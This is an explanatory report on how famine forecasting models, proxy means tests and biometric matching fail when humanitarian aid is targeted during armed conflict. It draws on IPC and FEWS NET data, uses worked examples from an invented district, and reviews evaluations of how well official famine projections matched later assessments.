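# Failure Modes of Predictive AI Used for Humanitarian Targeting in Armed Conflict

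## How aid agencies use prediction to decide who gets help

Humanitarian targeting is the selection of the areas, households and individuals that receive aid. Agencies working in armed conflicts have far less food and money than people need, and they often cannot visit the places where need is worst, so they rely on estimates. Statistical models forecast which districts will go hungry, formulas estimate which families are poorest, and biometric software compares the fingerprint, iris or face of each person collecting aid with a stored record. These tools make mistakes in any setting, but war adds further problems. Conditions become less like those in a model's training data, aid records can reach a warring party, and people wrongly excluded may have no one to hold accountable.

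The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, defines targeting as "the process of selecting communities, households and/or individuals for assistance", and an independent evaluation published by WFP (2026) adopts this definition. The evaluation uses a separate term, prioritization, for choosing among people already found to be in need when there is not enough money to help them all. Armed forces use "targeting" to mean choosing whom and what to attack. Military and humanitarian targeting overlap only where aid data helps an army or armed group find people.

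Many organisations are involved in humanitarian targeting. WFP hands out food and cash. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, registers refugees and so holds many of the records used in later decisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) works on both sides of front lines and has strong reasons to guard its lists of names. OCHA, the UN's coordination office, adds up the number of people in need and compiles funding appeals. Host governments grant or refuse access and often help to classify hunger in their own territory, and in a civil war they are also a warring party. Donor governments pay, and WFP reports that it tightened its selection procedures from 2023 under pressure from donors for greater assurance. Local organisations do much of the registration. Companies supply scanners, databases and models. One UN initiative, Disha, works with partners such as Google and McKinsey on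 tools that detect mass movements of people in anonymised phone data, according to Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026).

### Is this area in crisis?

Dorrin is an invented district of 100,000 people in a country at civil war. An agency planning next season's deliveries needs to know how hungry its people are now and how hungry they will be. Agencies usually measure this with the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the name of both a five-phase scale and the UN-backed body that applies it. The US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) uses the same scale. The version below is condensed from FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?*, with made-up shares for Dorrin.

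| Phase | What it means for a household | Share of Dorrin's people | Share in this phase or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Minimal | Meets food and other basic needs | 42% | 100% |
| 2, Stressed | Eats just enough, but cannot afford some other essentials | 30% | 58% |
| 3, Crisis | Goes short of food, or avoids it only by using up what it lives from | 15% | 28% |
| 4, Emergency | Has large food gaps, or avoids them only by emergency measures such as liquidating assets | 9% | 13% |
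| 5, Catastrophe or Famine | Has an extreme lack of food, with starvation and death evident | 4% | 4% |

An area takes the highest phase that at least 20% of its people have reached or passed. Dorrin has 28% in Phase 3 or worse but only 13% in Phase 4 or worse, so the map shows Phase 3, although 13,000 people there are in a worse phase. Near the cut-off, a small change can alter the label. Dorrin would move to Phase 4 if 7,000 people slipped from Phase 3 to Phase 4, but not if 6,000 did. Existing aid also affects the label. FEWS NET's maps flag areas that would probably be at least one phase worse without food aid, so a mild phase may be a result of aid rather than a sign that people could do without it.

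Famine has stricter rules. At least 20% of households must face an extreme lack of food, at least 30% of young children must be acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 must be dying each day, which in Dorrin would mean 20 deaths a day. Analysts classify a famine "with solid evidence" when they have clear evidence for all three thresholds, and "with reasonable evidence" when they have it for two and judge that the area has probably crossed the third. Phase 5 is called Catastrophe when it applies to households and Famine when it applies to an area, so the 4,000 people at the bottom of Dorrin's table are in Catastrophe even though the district is not in Famine.

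IPC and FEWS NET assign phases differently. In an IPC analysis, a technical working group in the country, drawn from many organisations, weighs surveys of diet, malnutrition and deaths alongside other evidence and tries to agree on a phase. If the group finds a famine, or cannot agree on whether there is one, a committee of independent experts reviews the case. As IPC (2024) explains, the IPC leaves the public declaration of famine to governments and international agencies, and many people will have died by the time it comes.

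FEWS NET, which the US aid agency USAID set up in 1985, does not need that consensus. Its *How We Make Projections* lays out eight steps. Analysts fix the area and period, classify current conditions, write down assumptions about the coming months, work out how these would affect household income and food, classify the result for households and then for the area, and list events that could change it. Every four months, they project conditions eight months ahead and publish the scenario they consider most likely, so the projected phase can leave out a famine that is plausible but not the most likely outcome. An independent network can publish even when partners disagree or time is short, which matters where the host government is fighting in the area under analysis. But it gives up the cross-checking, and some of the local ownership, that a consensus brings.

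Both procedures rely on human judgement. FEWS NET defines the assumptions in its scenarios as "judgments", which may draw on data, past experience and expert opinion. Machine learning plays a supporting role. *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises* (Button, 2026) describes how FEWS NET uses AI to clean and standardise data, and language models to trace causes through thousands of old reports. It also reports that an attempt to track East African herds by satellite failed because the images were taken at noon, when the cattle were standing under trees.

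Researchers have also built models that forecast the phase directly. In *Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning*, Machefer, Ronco and colleagues (2026) used records of conflict, food prices, rainfall, displacement and population from 80 countries to predict whether each area would be in Phase 3 or worse three, six or nine months later. They present the work as a possible basis for an operational tool. Such a model learns to predict the official phase that IPC or FEWS NET analysts assign, rather than measuring hunger directly. Its training data therefore includes classifications that analysts got wrong or made after losing the surveys they relied on.

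Agencies also use forecasts to release money, an approach called anticipatory action. A fund pays out when a forecast crosses an agreed threshold, before the crisis peaks. This funding was still only about 1% of international humanitarian assistance in 2025, according to figures that Machefer and colleagues cite.

### Which households qualify?

Suppose the district of Dorrin gets a food programme with room for 5,000 of its 20,000 households. Choosing the district was the first step in selecting who gets help. Karlan and Thuysbaert's *Targeting Ultra Poor Households in Honduras and Peru* describes geographic selection as quick and cheap but usually less precise than other methods, so programmes often add a second method to select households within the chosen area.

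One such method is the proxy means test, a formula that estimates a household's poverty from traits a field worker can see or easily check. Statisticians survey a sample of households in detail and assign weights to the traits that go with low spending. Dorrin's formula might start at $2.00 of daily spending per person, subtract 15 cents for each child and 30 cents for mud walls, and admit any household below $1.00. A family with five children in a mud house scores $0.95 and qualifies. Their neighbours, with four children in a mud house, score $1.10 and do not qualify, even if shelling destroyed their shop last week, because the formula does not account for the shop.

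WFP's *Targeting Advisory* (2025) tells country offices not to select households by how well they have been eating, because such measures change with the season and with recent aid and are unreliable for a single household. The agency prefers criteria based on recent shocks and on stable traits such as family make-up and access to resources, and it wants staff to check these criteria with communities. The burnt shop could then count as a recent shock, if somebody asks about it and records the answer. Under WFP's *Joint Guidance for Targeting of Assistance to Meet Basic Needs*, staff can then apply the criteria to the registration database, or communities can draw up the list themselves.

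The standard proxy means test uses older statistical methods, usually a regression that fits on a page. Some newer systems use machine learning instead, or replace the household survey with mobile-phone records. People still choose the traits, the cut-off and the number of places in the programme, and the number of places often matters most.

### Is this the registered person?

The mother in the family with five children goes to collect her ration. When she registered, a scanner recorded her iris and stored a numerical template of it. At the counter, a scanner makes a new template, and software scores how similar the two are. If the score is above a threshold, she gets her food.

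Agencies also use the same technology for deduplication, a harder task in which the software compares each new registrant with everyone already enrolled to find people who have signed up twice. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches, in which the system takes two people for one, but it also turns away more people who are who they say they are. The rates of both errors may be different at a dusty distribution point than in a laboratory.

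Face matching now generally relies on neural networks, while fingerprint and iris matching grew out of older pattern-recognition techniques. Staff exercise judgement when they set the match threshold and when the software finds no match. If a mother registered to collect her family's aid is ill and sends her eldest daughter, the software may correctly find that the daughter's iris does not match, but the family will still receive nothing unless someone at the counter has the authority to overrule the result.

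### Measuring the errors

An exclusion error leaves out a person or area in need, and an inclusion error selects one that is not in need. WFP's *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025) works through an example with 100 households, 70 of them vulnerable. The criteria select 50 households, 40 of them vulnerable. The inclusion error is 20%, because 10 of the 50 selected households are not vulnerable. The exclusion error is 43%, because 30 of the 70 vulnerable households are left out.

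Computer scientists describe the same cases by how many the system gets right. Precision is the share of those selected who are in need (40 out of 50, or 80%), and recall is the share of those in need whom the system selects (40 out of 70, or 57%).

These percentages are easy to misread. With 50 places for 70 vulnerable households, even perfect criteria would leave out 20, an exclusion error of 29%. A lottery would on average produce an inclusion error of 30% and an exclusion error of 50%, so the criteria in the example do better than chance by 10 and 7 percentage points. WFP reports that design errors of 5–20% are typical across its country offices. It forbids tolerances of 50% or more, reasoning that selection would then be no better than random. That reasoning is only roughly right, because a lottery's error rates depend on how many people are in need and how many places there are.

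The note also separates design errors, where the criteria miss people in need, from implementation errors, where staff or local leaders apply sound criteria badly. In both cases, wrongful exclusion is harder to detect than wrongful inclusion because an agency must interview people who received nothing, which costs money and may be impossible if they live in places it cannot reach. A programme that surveys only its recipients can work out how many of them should not have received aid, but not who was wrongly left out.

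A model that forecasts crises by area gives each district a probability, and the user picks a cut-off above which districts are flagged. If 20 of 100 districts will be in crisis, a strict cut-off might flag 25 districts, 15 of them correctly, for a precision of 60% (15 of 25) and a recall of 75% (15 of 20). A looser cut-off might flag 40 districts, 18 of them correctly, which raises recall to 90% but lowers precision to 45%. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes this trade-off over all cut-offs in one number from 0 to 1. A model with no skill scores the share of districts in crisis, here 0.20. A PR-AUC of 0.60 would therefore show considerable skill in this example, but no skill in a country where 60% of districts are in crisis.

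A harder test is to compare the model with the persistence baseline, which forecasts no change from the last assessment. Suppose that 18 of the 100 districts were in crisis last time, and that four of them have since recovered while six others have fallen into crisis. Persistence flags the old 18, gets 14 of them right, and classifies 90 of the 100 districts correctly, compared with 85 for the model at its strict cut-off. But persistence misses all six new crises, which an early warning is meant to catch. Persistence also has no PR-AUC, because it gives a yes or no rather than a probability. Machefer and colleagues therefore compared their models' PR-AUC with the no-skill value and used other scores to compare the models with persistence, paying particular attention to areas whose status had changed over time.

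### Need and money in 2025

UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) reports that 266 million people in 47 countries and territories were in Phase 3 or worse in 2025, almost 23% of the population that analysts covered. About 39 million of them were in Phase 4 and 1.4 million in Phase 5, according to Food Security Portal. The IPC identified famine in Gaza Governorate and in parts of Sudan. Totals vary with coverage, and ReliefWeb's *Acute Food Insecurity in 2025* reports 318 million people across 68 countries.

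International humanitarian funding fell by 20% in a single year, to $33.3 billion, as Eastleigh Voice's *Global humanitarian aid falls to decade low as donor funding shrinks* reports. UN-coordinated appeals raised $16.6 billion, or 35% of the amount requested, which was the largest gap on record according to Knowledge4Policy's *Global Humanitarian Assistance Report 2026* (2026). The United States accounted for much of the fall. Its contribution to the appeals dropped from $11 billion in 2024 to $2.5 billion, according to figures up to November 2025 in Humanitarian Action's *Under fire and under pressure*.

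In mid-2025 agencies responded by "hyper-prioritizing". They narrowed their focus from the 178.7 million people they had planned to help to 114.4 million, which left 36% of the original group off the priority list even before any errors from formulas or scanners. For 2026, Humanitarian Action's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) counted 239 million people in need at its launch and prioritised 87 million. By November UNHCR had raised $2.9 billion of the $8.5 billion it sought for the year, according to Al-Monitor's *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 bn in 2027* (2026).

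Automation appeals to agencies in this position because a model can cover districts that no survey team has the budget to visit. Machefer and colleagues recommend forecasting as a way to act earlier and more efficiently while budgets shrink. But scarcity also makes the selection harder. WFP warns that design errors tend to grow when an agency can help only some of the vulnerable. A crude formula can tell a destitute family from a comfortable one, but ranking thousands of destitute families against each other is much more difficult.

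## Why statistical theory expects these models to fail in war

Engineers train a forecasting model on past records and then apply it to new ones, on the assumption that both come from the same distribution. For any district, let x stand for the inputs, such as rainfall, food prices and recorded attacks, and let y stand for the outcome, which is 1 if the district is in crisis and 0 if it is not. The joint distribution of the two is

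P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is how often a set of inputs occurs, and P(y|x) is the chance of crisis given those inputs. The model estimates P(y|x) from past data. War can change either probability, and it can also destroy the records needed to detect the change.

### Inputs outside past experience

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs, P(x), while the relationship between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), stays the same. Button quotes Dave English, a FEWS NET engineer, who gives the example of the war in Ukraine, when major producers of wheat and fertiliser stopped exporting and prices soared. English asks how a global model could account for a shock that is absent from its training data.

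Chen and Xia (2026) formalize this problem in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Where new inputs fall outside the range of the training data, that data cannot determine P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, because any value fits the old records equally well. The model's output then depends on its design. Machefer and colleagues ran much of their analysis on boosted decision trees, which split each input at thresholds learned from past data and treat every value beyond the last threshold alike. Such a model would treat a ninefold price rise the same as the largest rise on record. This may do little harm if the model only has to identify whether a district is in crisis, but it makes a bad season hard to distinguish from starvation.

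Inputs that are individually familiar can also occur in unfamiliar combinations. IPC's *SUDAN* (2026), a snapshot published in May, relied on forecasts of average to above-average rain and projected that food supplies would improve from October. In October, IPC's *SUDAN* alert reported severe drought across more than half the country. Past records include many droughts and wars, but far fewer severe droughts in the fourth year of a war.

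Chen and Xia propose measuring such shifts by pairing each new case with similar old ones and comparing the outcomes. The method requires known outcomes from the new conditions, and an agency does not have these for a town it cannot enter.

### A different frequency of crisis

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines label shift as a change in P(y), the frequency of each class, while P(x|y) stays fixed. In this setting, crisis becomes more or less common, but districts in crisis look the same as before. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) must then change too, so the same warning signs imply a different level of risk.

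If 50 of 1,000 districts are in crisis, a model with 80% recall catches 40 of them. If it also raises false alarms in 10% of the 950 calm districts, it wrongly flags another 95. Only 40 of the 135 flagged districts are then in crisis, a precision of about 30%, so officials will learn to treat an alert as weak evidence.

In Afghanistan, Machefer and colleagues found 29.3% of records in crisis under FEWS NET, whose data begin in 2011, and 90.7% under the IPC and its West African counterpart, whose data begin only in 2017. With the same recall and false alarm rate as before, precision would be 77% at the lower share and 99% at the higher. Officials who still read an alert as a three-in-ten chance would be ignoring near-certainties. (The Afghan gap is not a pure case of label shift, because the two systems also assign phases differently.)

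If only the frequency of crises has changed, the model is fairly easy to correct. Analysts need a representative survey to estimate the new share of districts in crisis, and can then adjust the model's probabilities to match.

### When a siege changes what rain and prices mean

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so that the same rainfall or price no longer implies the same level of hunger. Sudan in 2025 is an example. FEWS NET's *Famine (IPC Phase 5) is underway in Al-Fasher and Kadugli* (2025) describes rainfall and cropping conditions that year as generally favourable. In peacetime, good rain predicts a good harvest and falling prices. But the Rapid Support Forces, one of the two main warring parties, had surrounded Al-Fasher with an earthen wall that cut off nearly all food, and sorghum and millet cost five to nine times as much there as in Tawila, the nearest town. The link between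 rain and food had weakened in calmer regions too. FEWS NET expected below-average production in Sudan's eastern breadbasket, where farmers faced damaged irrigation, stolen machinery and late planting.

War can change the relationship between aid and hunger that a model has learned. WFP reportedly sent cash to about 260,000 people in Al-Fasher. FEWS NET thought the cash was unlikely to have helped them much, because food and banknotes were scarce and people struggled to use digital transfers. A model trained on places where shops were open would predict less hunger because of that cash.

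Covariate, label and concept shift can also occur together. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) traces them to changes in an unobserved cause that affects both the inputs and the outcome. A siege is such a cause if the dataset has no column for it. It simultaneously raises prices, makes crisis more common and breaks the link between harvest and diet. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome rose with the input inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope.

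*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes concept shift as prevalent in tabular data, the rows and columns that aid agencies use, because of missing variables and hidden causes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it the hardest shift for any learning system, since no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relationship it is trying to learn. Reddy and colleagues find, however, that adding a stand-in for the hidden cause helps. In a siege, that might be the price gap between a town and its nearest neighbour, or the number of trucks getting through, but the force besieging the town can usually stop the price reports too.

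### Violence that hides its own effects

Data are "missing not at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. Fighting creates this pattern because it makes people hungry and keeps survey teams away. IPC (2025) classified Kadugli in Famine and estimated that conditions in besieged Dilling were similar, but it lacked the data to classify Dilling. The last round of data collection in Al-Fasher took place in March 2025, seven months before the town fell.

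Missing data can keep a place off the list of worries altogether. In September 2025 the IPC named 20 areas at risk of famine, in addition to the two towns already in it. As IPC (2026) acknowledges, Um Baru and Kernoi were not among them. Data from December then put acute malnutrition among young children at 52.9% in Um Baru and 34% in Kernoi, against a famine threshold of 30%. (Malnutrition alone does not establish a famine, and the IPC did not declare one there.)

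A modeller has to fill in missing data with something. In a province with ten towns, for example, sorghum might cost $1 a kilo in nine of them and $7 in the tenth, which is under siege. The tenth town's market has stopped reporting prices, and nobody has recorded the dozen attacks that fighters carried out there. If the modeller fills in the missing price with the average of the other towns and the missing attack count with zero, the besieged town appears in the dataset as cheap and peaceful. Carrying forward its last known price has much the same effect, because that price dates from before the siege.

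Machefer and colleagues used several of these fillers. They entered zero for missing conflict events and missing displacement figures, gave areas without a matching market the national average price, and carried the last price forward when a series broke off. Zero is a sensible default for conflict events, because databases list attacks and most places without an entry had none. But the model then cannot distinguish a month without attacks from one whose attacks went unreported. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024), which estimates the uncertainty in a leading database of war deaths, warns that its estimates cannot cover events that reporting missed completely. Two of the models that Machefer and colleagues tested can handle missing values directly, which is safer, but this doesn't help once those values have been filled in. Even their fuller dataset excluded records missing more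 than 20% of the inputs.

More elaborate ways of filling gaps can also go wrong. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) develops a method for estimating deaths in Gaza and tests it on simulated data. When a machine learning model filled the gaps before estimation, the error grew quickly as more values went missing, reaching about 20%. The alternative that performed better depends on the assumption that recorded information explains which values are missing, and a siege can easily make that assumption false.

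The same problem occurs outside war. FEWS NET's satellite images of East Africa were taken at noon and missed the cattle sheltering under trees. Buying more noon images would only have made the wrong count look more certain. Catching the mistake took someone who knew how cattle behave at midday.

Data gaps also affect the official classifications that the models learn to predict. Of the 195 areas in the IPC's May 2026 analysis of Sudan, 79 kept their previous classification because analysts judged conditions largely unchanged, and only 56 had an update based on newly available data. Projections covered only those 56. Wherever analysts carry a phase forward, the persistence baseline, which predicts no change, is automatically correct, and a model that has learned to predict no change will also appear accurate.

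Funding shortages and restrictions on data collection can also leave gaps in the data, even without violence. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* reports that 18 of 65 countries and territories selected for a 2025 global analysis had no usable data on acute food insecurity. It attributes the gaps to funding and priorities, as well as restrictions on collecting or sharing data. WFP's household interviews fell from 1.1 million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025. Budget cuts do not necessarily fall hardest on the hungriest places, so they may bias the data less than sieges do, but they leave fewer surveys to check predictions against.

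### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a famine forecast is meant to change the outcome it predicts, by bringing food. Hope Michelson, an economist who has studied the accuracy of IPC classifications, describes the problem in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity*: "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong." *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls predictions that influence their own target "performative." Some of these predictions fulfil themselves, while others defeat themselves, as when a traffic app predicts that a road will be empty and sends every driver down it.

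Suppose that without aid, 40% of people in Dorrin, the invented district, would be in Phase 3 or worse each season, and that each percentage point in the published forecast attracts enough aid to lower that share by half a point. The outcome is then 40% minus half the forecast. If an agency forecasts 40%, the outcome is 20%, and the forecast looks far too high. If the agency retrains its model on that result and forecasts 20% next season, less aid comes and 30% of people are in Phase 3 or worse. If it then forecasts 30%, the outcome is 25%. With repeated retraining, the forecast and the outcome converge at about 26.7%.

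At that point the model scores perfectly, but about 6,700 more people are in crisis than if the agency had kept publishing the inaccurate 40% forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a point performatively stable and compare it to an echo chamber, because the data the model helps produce never contradict it. Retraining reaches a stable point only if forecasts affect outcomes weakly enough. If each percentage point in the forecast lowered the outcome by 1.5 points, Dorrin's forecasts would swing between 40% and zero.

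Anticipatory action can make an accurate forecast impossible. Suppose a fund pays out whenever the forecast is 30% or more, and the payment cuts the outcome from 40% to 20%. Any forecast below 30% then leads to an outcome of 40%, and any other forecast leads to 20%, so no forecast can match its outcome. Economists proved in the 1950s that a self-consistent forecast exists if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, but a payment trigger makes the outcome jump. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasters can always find predictions that meet the weaker standard of calibration, which means being right on average over many cases. It adds that such predictions are not always desirable. The 26.7% forecast for Dorrin is an example.

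War makes this effect uneven. FEWS NET judged in October 2025 that food aid was probably preventing a worse phase in five localities of Darfur. Al-Fasher had received no direct food aid for over a year, so a forecast could have done little to change the outcome there. A model trained on both kinds of place may learn from the aided ones that severe warning signs tend to be followed by mild outcomes, and then predict outcomes that are too mild in places aid cannot reach. Modellers could correct for this with good records of who received what, but recorded deliveries may not match the food people ate. Only comparisons of past projections with later assessments can show how much aid has changed the scores.

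### People who respond to the model

People may also change a model's inputs on purpose. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success in school. The paper connects this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

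In Dorrin, the family with four children and mud walls scored $1.10 and narrowly missed the $1.00 cut-off. Listing a fifth child would lower their score to $0.95, whether they invented the child or took in a nephew who needed a home anyway. If enough families do this, the number of children on the form becomes a worse guide to poverty, a concept shift caused by the agency's use of the formula. Places in the programme then go to families who have worked out the rule instead of equally poor families who have not. Field experiments can measure how often applicants do this.

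Governments and armed groups can distort far more than a single database record. Maxwell and Hailey, in *The Politics of Information and Analysis in Famines and Extreme Emergencies*, draw on case studies of six countries, including Yemen, Somalia and South Sudan. They argue that states, and armed groups such as al Shabaab in Somalia or Ansar Allah in Yemen, do not want to admit to mass hunger under their rule. Such an authority can keep a whole district out of the data by refusing a survey team entry or by no longer releasing price data. An authority that profits from aid convoys has an incentive to exaggerate need instead. Maxwell and Hailey also criticise analysts for paying little attention to which data are missing and why.

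The analysts who assign the official phases may adjust them in anticipation of how others will use them. Michelson and colleagues examined nearly 10,000 IPC assessments from 33 countries and found a suspicious cluster of areas just under the 20% threshold for Phase 3. They estimated that 293.1 million people were in Phase 3 or worse, compared with 226.9 million in the official figures. They suspect that committees fear accusations of exaggeration and choose the lower figure when the evidence conflicts. A model trained on these classifications would reproduce this bias toward lower figures and still score well when tested against the same classifications.

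### True and apparent performance

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 districts are in crisis. Suppose war cuts the model's recall from 80% to 50%, leaves its false alarm rate unchanged, and prevents measurement in ten of the crisis districts. Evaluators leave those ten out, so the score they report depends on which ten are missing.

| | Crises counted | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
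|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 50 | 40 | 10 | 95 | 80% | 30% |
| During the war, true figures | 50 | 25 | 25 | 95 | 50% | 21% |
| Apparent, if the model caught half of the hidden ten | 40 | 20 | 20 | 95 | 50% | 17% |
| Apparent, if it missed all ten | 40 | 25 | 15 | 95 | 63% | 21% |
| Apparent, if it caught all ten | 40 | 15 | 25 | 95 | 38% | 14% |

The model could therefore look better or worse than it is. The most worrying case is that it missed all ten. This is also quite likely, because the fighting that keeps out the survey team tends to wipe out the price and conflict reports on which the forecast depends. Apparent recall would then be 63%, while true recall would be 50%. True overall accuracy, the share of districts classified correctly, would fall only from 89.5% to 88%, and a model that flagged no districts would score 95%.

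The drop in recall and the ten hidden districts are invented figures. Theory can identify ways for a model to fail, but it cannot predict whether recall will fall by two points or forty in a given war. The effects of war on a model can also offset each other. For instance, more frequent crises raise precision, while a siege that breaks the link between rain and hunger lowers it. Measuring these effects requires outcome data from the war itself, and those data are scarcest where the models are most likely to be wrong.

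## Official famine projections checked against later assessments

A forecasting model's score is only as reliable as the official classifications used to calculate it. According to *An independent evaluation of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network* (Bertetti et al., 2024), researchers have trained and tested models on FEWS NET's phase classifications since at least 2019, and many also use its projections as the benchmark to beat.

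IPC assessments also guide about $6 billion of humanitarian aid a year, according to *Global Estimates Systematically Undercount Acute Hunger* (Michelson, Lentz and colleagues, 2025). Some anticipatory funds depend directly on the projections. *Food Insecurity Projections for Anticipatory Action* (Seyffer, Schauss and colleagues) describes a Red Cross plan for Somalia, approved in 2024, that pays out only when both a drought forecast and an index built from FEWS NET's projections cross their thresholds.

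Evaluators compare a district's projected phase with the phase analysts assign when the projected period arrives, because no instrument measures the true phase.

### How often the projections match

*Validating Famine Early Warning Systems Network projections of food security in Africa* (Backer and Billing, 2021) compares FEWS NET's medium-term projections for 25 African countries, from July 2009 to June 2020, with the assessment of current conditions in FEWS NET's next report. The comparison used grid cells half a degree across (roughly 55 kilometres). Projections matched assessments 84% of the time. Accuracy fell sharply as hunger got worse, and the errors tended to overstate the hunger that analysts later found.

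Howe, Fitzpatrick and Maxwell (2024), citing Backer and Billing's work, report in *Five levels of famine prevention* that the rate for famine was only 29%. They suggest the charitable explanation that a Phase 5 forecast may bring in enough food, even if late, to stop the famine. This is the self-defeating forecast described in the previous section. Backer and Billing also link the pattern of errors to differences in humanitarian response, but also to climate and conflict.

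Aid can't explain the whole fall, because it can make a projection look too severe but can hardly explain why conditions turned out worse than projected. The pattern also arises partly because Phase 5 is the top of the scale and Phase 1 is the bottom, so a wrong Phase 5 forecast is always too high and a wrong Phase 1 forecast is always too low. Any forecaster who makes random mistakes will therefore seem alarmist about the worst places and complacent about the best ones. To isolate the effect of aid, an evaluator would have to compare severe forecasts that brought a large response with equally severe ones that brought little.

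Bertetti and colleagues repeated the exercise for 24 African countries and Yemen, using reports published since 2016. They used the areas that FEWS NET classifies instead of a grid. Each area is the overlap between a district and a livelihood zone (a region whose people get their food and income in similar ways). A grid counts a large, thinly populated zone many times, which can distort the average. They compared each near-term projection with the current assessment in the following report and found 78% agreement. Of the errors, 98.7% were off by only one phase.

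A persistence baseline, which repeats the last assessment, scored 76%, two percentage points below FEWS NET's analysts, who used scenarios and local contacts. Using the worse of the last two assessments scored 74%, and copying the assessment from the same season a year earlier scored 67%.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge an early warning because it doesn't show how many changes were correctly projected. In 1,000 areas, a persistence score of 76% means that 760 kept their phase and 240 changed. FEWS NET's 78% means 780 correct projections. If it got 722 of the stable areas right, it correctly projected 58 of the 240 changes, or 24%. If it got only 684 of the stable areas right, it correctly projected 96 changes, or 40%. Either record would score 78%, but the second would be far more useful to an agency deciding where to send food early.

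Agreement was also below average in countries at war. It was about 92% in Uganda and Cameroon, where conditions were more stable or better understood, but 60% in South Sudan and 57% in Somalia. Bertetti and colleagues attribute most of South Sudan's low score to sudden, unexpected violence. In Somalia, one of the worst results came in late 2019, when analysts expected poor rain after a long drought but floods came instead. Bertetti and colleagues also summarise earlier work on the Horn of Africa, which traced the vast majority of errors to unforeseen climate disasters and conflict.

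Projections were about 3% less accurate from 2020 onward than in 2017–2019, despite more data, partly because analysts overestimated the immediate effect of Covid-19. In the summer of 2020, they projected Phase 4 in parts of Yemen and Sudan that did not reach it. The evaluation gives every area equal weight, so a mistake about a crowded district counts the same as a mistake about an almost empty one.

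### Two systems in Somalia

Seyffer and colleagues compared FEWS NET with the IPC in Somalia from 2017 to 2025. They gave each district the phase that covered most of its land and checked whether the projected phase matched a later assessment from the same system. The checks differed because the two systems publish on different calendars.

| | FEWS NET | IPC |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of projections and later assessments | 24 | 12 |
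| How far ahead the projections looked | About 4–8 months | Mostly 2–5 months |
| Month used for the check | First month of the projected period | Month after the projected period ended |
| Same phase | 61.8% | 64.5% |
| Projection too severe | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Projection too mild | 11.6% | 13.6% |

The gap of 2.7 points is too small, and the checks are too different, to show that the IPC forecasts better. Its shorter horizon probably raises its score, though checking its projections after the projected period has ended probably lowers it. Three IPC assessment periods between June 2021 and July 2022, during a severe drought when forecasting mattered most, are also missing because the data were not available by district.

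Both systems did worst where money depends on them. They were most reliable when they projected Phase 2. For Phases 3 and 4, agreement dropped below 50%, and a projection of Phase 4 was more likely to precede a milder assessment than a matching one. The largest errors came towards the end of major droughts or just after them, which suggests that analysts expected the damage to last longer than it did. (Aid also tends to peak late in a drought, so the timing fits that explanation too.)

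Aid could explain only the misses that were too severe, which in the table are about 70% of FEWS NET's misses and about 62% of the IPC's. The share aid actually explains is probably lower, since FEWS NET's analysts already consider expected assistance when they build their scenarios, and only aid beyond what they expected would make a sound projection look wrong.

Seyffer and colleagues interpret the tendency to overestimate severity as precaution, which they consider appropriate when missing a crisis would lead to deaths. The pattern alone does not show that the analysts intended it.

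A lean in the projections affects a fund in the same way whether or not it is deliberate. The two systems' assessments of current conditions were almost identical on average (2.26 and 2.28 on the five-phase scale), but their projections differed. In some central and southern districts, FEWS NET projected Phase 4 or 5 in 20–30% of months, while the IPC did so in no more than 10%. A fund that switched from one source to the other without resetting its threshold would pay out far more or far less often, even if hunger had not changed.

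### What a match can prove

A match between a projection and the next assessment means that the analysts' expectations agreed with their own later judgement. Such comparisons show whether analysts tend to overreact and in which countries they are regularly surprised, but not whether the projection or the assessment described hunger correctly.

A projection can score better when fighting prevents the later survey. Suppose analysts project that 18% of a district's people will be in Phase 3 or worse, which puts the district in Phase 2, but the true figure is 28%. The projection counts as a miss if a survey team gets in and finds 28%, but as a hit if fighters turn the team back and the analysts keep their estimate of 18%.

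Agreement between FEWS NET and the IPC is only slightly stronger evidence. The IPC technical manual lists FEWS NET as a partner, and analysts in both systems often rely on the same surveys and reports. Their similar averages for Somalia may therefore be based on the same evidence.

Even a new survey may not show whether a famine projection was right. *Anatomy of a famine*, a study of Ayod County in South Sudan, describes three surveys within a few months of 2017 that gave conflicting results. One found hunger at the level of Phase 5, and another covered too small an area. In the third, more than half of the sampled clusters had received food in the two weeks before the interviews. That survey first put deaths from causes other than injury at 2.03 per 10,000 people a day, just over the famine threshold of two. The final report used a recall period of 126 days instead of 107, and the rate fell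 to 1.89, so an evaluator could have scored a famine projection for Ayod as right or wrong from the same survey.

Household surveys give the official phases some support. *A monthly sub-national Harmonized Food Insecurity Dataset* (2025), from the same group as the crisis forecasts described earlier, matches a measure from WFP surveys of how often families skip meals or borrow food with more than 23,000 FEWS NET classifications and 32,000 from the IPC and its West African counterpart. The measure rose steadily with the official phase, so the scale seems to put places in roughly the right order. However, analysts also use such surveys to assign phases, and the official figures could still be too low everywhere even if the order is correct.

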